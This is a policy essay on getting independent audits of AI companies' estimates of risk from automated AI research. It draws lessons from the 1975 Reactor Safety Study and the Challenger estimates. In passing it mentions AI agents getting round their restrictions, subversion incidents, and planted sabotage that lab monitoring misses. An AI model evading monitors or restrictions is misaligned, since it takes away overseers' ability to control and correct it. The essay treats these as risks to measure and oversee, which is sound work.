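The argument starts from the fact that AI companies hold the data, which hardly anyone disputes. Chan and colleagues write that much of the evidence about a software-driven intelligence explosion will exist only inside these companies, partly because they use new systems internally first.

The laboratories also have conflicting incentives when they assess their own models. A high estimate of risk can bring regulation or trigger costly precautions under a company's own policy, but a high estimate of capability helps the company attract investors and staff. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies to publicise strong results on research benchmarks and perhaps omit weak ones, although the same companies might understate how much they have automated. Readers who don't know which incentive is stronger can't correct the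 estimates for bias.

A company's risk assessment can be right even if the company has an interest in the result. Anthropic raised its own risk rating for automated research from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, which an entirely self-serving company would not have done. METR had agreed with the earlier rating, but found that Anthropic's argument for it left out acceleration short of full automation. This supports the premise that outsiders find errors in a risk model that insiders miss. The people who build a model are badly placed to notice something they left out.

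The last premise is that the people who assess the risk do not bear most of it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, and an AI company's owners can lose at most the $1 trillion the company is worth. A precaution that cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $20 billion to the world but only $1 billion to the owners. Strictly, this is a reason for outsiders to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the company could still estimate the risk. But the two jobs are hard to separate while companies rate risk in words, because calling a risk "low" partly means judging it acceptable.

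Together, the premises support letting someone without a stake check the estimate against the laboratory's data, but they don't show that everybody should see the data. The premise that outside review finds serious errors needs the most evidence, and two American inquiries provide some.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of the risk of serious reactor accidents. It wanted a basis for advising Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, the law that limits the nuclear industry's liability. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He planned to use fault trees to add up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. One of the Commission's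 advisers was persuaded by the method but wondered whether the agency dared to do the study.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation and published the final report in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. It put a nearby resident's yearly chance of being killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion.

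Critics objected to the calculations and to how the study's staff had handled comments on the draft. After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with his misgivings, it appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. After a year's work, they reported that they could not tell whether the study's probability of a core meltdown was too high or too low, but were certain that the range around it was too narrow (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

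Their reasons were that the study had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods, and dealt inadequately with single causes that disable several safeguards at once. It also overstated the risk in some ways, for instance by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

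A range that is too narrow can mislead even if its centre is correct. Suppose a government would act on any risk that might plausibly exceed 5 per cent. It would not act on an estimate of 1 per cent with a range from 0.3 to 3 per cent, but it would act on the same estimate with a range from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing the agency's endorsement of the study's executive summary. The NRC no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, and its staff could send out further copies of the study only with the review attached.

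The reviewers nevertheless considered the fault-tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The study had shown that small coolant leaks and human errors contributed substantially to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the agency's priorities did not reflect this. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

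The nuclear industry disputed part of the verdict. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average most likely overstated the risk, by a factor of 12. But it agreed with the reviewers' main point, finding the error range too small by a factor of 13. Another industry report, cited in the journal paper *WASH-1400* (1981), accepted only that the range was perhaps too narrow, and not necessarily "greatly" so.

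Publication alone had not exposed these problems. People submitted more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft, yet the NRC later admitted that the peer review had been inadequate. Lewis and colleagues called the study "inscrutable" because readers could hardly follow any calculation through it. A published method therefore helps only if outsiders can repeat the calculation. The later review succeeded because its members had a year to examine the study in detail and, as Lewis wrote to the chairman, the commissioners never tried to influence them.

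Their review also came almost three years after the study. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a review that took as long would be about six to twelve reports out of date. The NRC moved faster in 1989, when it requested a peer review of its next big reactor study while that study was still a draft.

### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they thought the loss of a shuttle was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports answers from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle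 every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

He also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
| --- | --- |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

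The managers who ran the programme and the company that sold the engines gave the lowest risk estimates, and the independent engineer gave the highest. Marshall's engineers estimated the risk at more than 300 times their managers' figure.

NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before the Challenger accident, too few to settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79 per cent if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and nearly 100 per cent if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was right. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 22 per cent on the engineers' figure and 0.025 per cent on the managers'. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

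Better evidence existed before the Challenger accident. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate of solid-fuel rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not down to 1 in 1,000.

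Officials also treated the survival of earlier flights as proof of safety. On one of those flights, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal to a depth of one-third of its radius. Because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep, they claimed a "safety factor of three", although the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. A laboratory could make the same mistake about AI agents that get round their restrictions without doing harm.

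The Challenger case complicates the premise that outsiders find the errors, because NASA's own engineers already had much better numbers than their managers. Feynman's advantage was that he could question the engineers and publish their answers without the managers' consent. Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, he could have published Marshall's estimate of 1 in 300 only if NASA had confirmed it or he could have established it independently.

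Both cases show that a respected organisation can publish a confident figure that its own evidence doesn't support. The remedy was a year of independent technical review in one case and access to staff in the other. Because both cases are famous for estimates that failed, they don't show how often inside estimates are right.

### What publication could give away

Trade secrets are the most common reason for keeping the data private. The worry is justified, since thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). But some figures are more sensitive than others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in sensitivity and computing power's share of research spending as moderate. They rate the breakdown of compute as highly sensitive, because it would show rivals how much compute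 a laboratory has and how productively it uses it. Unfortunately, that breakdown is also needed to estimate the return to research.

An auditor could calculate the return to research from the confidential figures and publish only the result, with a range. This would reveal little to competitors, but readers could not check it. Rasmussen's study had the same problem. A second auditor could partly solve this by repeating the calculation from the same data without seeing the first answer.

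Secrets can also leak through the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a "clean team" examines confidential documents in isolation and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors could also work on company premises with monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side keep its material hidden from the other, but so far only on small systems outside normal use.

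Another objection is that publishing figures on the pace of research could spur rivals to race. A laboratory that learns a competitor has doubled its pace might cut its own safety work to catch up, and governments might react the same way. This is plausible, although there is little evidence about how companies respond to such figures. Laboratories already announce impressive figures when it suits them, such as the share of research that Claude leads. If they keep the rest secret, rivals will react to the most alarming numbers. In the late 1950s, American politicians demanded more missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union, and satellite photographs later showed that the gap did not exist.

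Publishing the figures late would reduce the pressure to race but would also weaken the warning. In the 17-month acceleration calculated earlier, progress in month 11 is about 2.4 times as fast as at the start. If publication lagged by six months, the public would learn this in month 17, when progress would be nearly ten times as fast as at the start. Any delay should therefore apply only to the public and competitors, and a government body should see the figures at once.

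Publishing some details could help an attacker, such as a list of the actions that AI agents may take without approval, or a description of sabotage that a laboratory's monitoring failed to catch. Future models may also train on that description. The percentage of planted sabotage attempts that the monitoring missed reveals much less, and a risk model needs that percentage rather than the description. Companies can publish the percentage now and the details after they have fixed the weakness, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Most other inputs to the estimate, such as headcounts and spending shares, would not help anyone build a weapon.

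### Who would do the checking

Few people outside the laboratories could do this work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in external safety testing of frontier AI together had only a few hundred full-time staff. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Many potential auditors work at the laboratories, but hiring them creates another conflict of interest. A waiting period before they may audit a former employer protects independence but worsens the shortage.

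Outsiders may also lack the context to know what matters. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can be accurate about what it examined but still give a wrong picture of the company. An auditor might study the public version of a model while an internal version with wider permissions does the research. Or the company might change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. They therefore want auditors to assess whole companies rather than single models, and to let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. But outsiders can find some errors without that context. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted missing survey answers as "no", which took the data and a reason to look rather than years of experience in training models.

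Auditors who depend on the company they audit may overlook problems. Brundage and colleagues fear that such auditors would become rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, but even an unpaid evaluator may not be invited back after publishing a harsh finding.

Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay the auditors instead. Insurers have a reason to assess risks accurately, because they lose money when they underestimate one. But an insurer can lose no more than it owns, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times that amount or a thousand times. A levy seems better for catastrophic risks, and it would be cheap. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $10 million a year for auditors would be about 0.05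 per cent of its annual research and development spending. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular scheme, because there is little evidence about which works.

A levy would not guarantee access, which requires either legal powers for the auditor or a rule that penalizes refusal. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need say so in their published opinion, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw a similar adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

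### Measures that companies learn to meet

Once a figure has consequences, companies have a reason to change the figure without changing what it measures. If a law required a pause when Claude led 50 per cent of Anthropic's research, staff could replace each general request to Claude with several specific ones. Claude would then lead less of the research by Anthropic's definition, even though it did the same work.

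The best objection to publishing every detail of a method is that a company that knows which tasks an auditor will use can train its models on similar ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and keep some of their tests private. Auditors can still publish the definitions and formulas.

Figures that a company also uses for another purpose are harder to manipulate. Companies already add up their research spending for budgets and tax returns, so misreporting how much of it goes to computing power would mean keeping two sets of accounts. Publishing a figure also makes it harder to manipulate. A company might want to show investors a high degree of automation and regulators a low one, but it can't easily do both if they read the same number.

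### Reporting, auditors, inspectors and public measurement

The easiest remedy is confidential reporting, since companies already keep many of the figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for reporting four of them: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to computing power. They suggest that the reports could be industry-wide totals.

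Totals protect trade secrets only if enough companies contribute. With two companies, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Totals also hide a sharp increase at a single company. Suppose four companies use the same amount of inference compute for research, and one increases its use tenfold while the others don't change theirs. The total rises by a factor of 3.25, just as it would if all four had increased their use by that factor. The risk is very different, because a single company could start an acceleration. A government therefore needs the individual figures, even if it publishes only the sum.

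The company also writes its own report, so someone else has to check it. Brundage and colleagues propose accredited auditors and four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one AI system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
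| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training logs, records of how the company divides its compute, past incidents, and interviews with staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models from the inside, and any decision or process | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including unannounced inspections of the hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

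They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment. METR's work at Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3, since the team has wide access to the company but can't normally see the design of the models.

Estimating the return to research requires records of how a company divides its compute, which auditors get access to at AAL-2. So auditors could supply one of the most important missing numbers without any new technology. AAL-4 would matter for an international agreement to limit automated research, because each side would have to rule out a secret programme by the other.

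However, the audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI, but omit acceleration. A laboratory could therefore pass without anyone having estimated whether its research loop sustains itself. A government that adopted the scheme would have to add that question.

Chan and colleagues suggest going further and legally requiring certain companies to host independent auditors or supervisors, as nuclear plants host resident inspectors from the NRC. A resident inspector could see an internal model without an invitation, before the company used it for research. But government authority doesn't guarantee independence. The NRC called Rasmussen's study "soundly based" and changed its position only after pressure from Congress. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse its control over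 AI research by slowing every company except a favoured one. Inspectors would therefore need oversight too, such as the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Publicly funded measurement avoids most of these problems because it needs nobody's permission. A public institute could maintain a capability index, estimate headcounts and computing power from public sources, and write the surveys that laboratories give their staff. It could publish its methods and data. But it wouldn't have access to the laboratories' internal information, so it could check some of what companies report but couldn't replace their reports.

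The most practical combination for now is confidential reporting by each company with an AAL-2 audit of the figures. Public measurement can begin at the same time. Resident inspectors would require new laws, and waiting for them would leave the companies' own figures unchecked.

### Who should produce each measurement

Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide most of their measures among companies, governments and third parties. The table builds on their division, and an asterisk marks an assignment they do not make. They say in general terms that third parties could corroborate companies' figures, so the whole column of checkers goes beyond their proposal. It follows from the two inquiries that nobody should be the only one to check their own figures.

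| Measurement | Producer | Checker | Audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI performance on research tasks | Companies | Outside testers, using tasks the companies haven't seen | The public* |
| Productivity gains of safety and capability teams | Companies, using surveys that third parties design | An auditor who interviews a random sample of staff | The public* |
| Speed-up from each new model | Companies, through trials of successive models* | An auditor who assigns projects to models at random | The public* |
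| Number of researchers | Companies, and third parties working from public sources | An auditor with access to staff records | The public* |
| Compute for experiments and for running AI researchers | Companies, and third parties working from public sources | An auditor with access to usage records | Governments, company by company*; the public, as industry totals* |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Companies | The company's financial auditor | Governments; the public* |
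| Algorithmic efficiency | A public institute that receives the companies' training compute in confidence* | A second research group | The public* |
| Pace of progress on a capability index | Epoch AI or a public institute* | Anyone, from the published scores | The public* |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, using surveys that third parties design | A resident inspector who interviews staff | Governments |
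| Errors that escaped review | Companies | An auditor who re-examines a random sample | Governments*; the public, as a rate and a total* |
| Subversion incidents | Companies | Embedded evaluators with access to the logs | Governments; the public, without hazardous detail* |
| Share of planted sabotage that monitoring misses | An outside team working in a copy of the company's systems* | A second team with different methods | Governments*; the public, as a percentage* |
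| Return to research and feedback into research | An embedded auditor* | A second auditor who repeats the calculation | The public, as a range* |
| Probability of catastrophe | The company and an independent panel, separately* | A standing review group like the one Lewis led | The public* |
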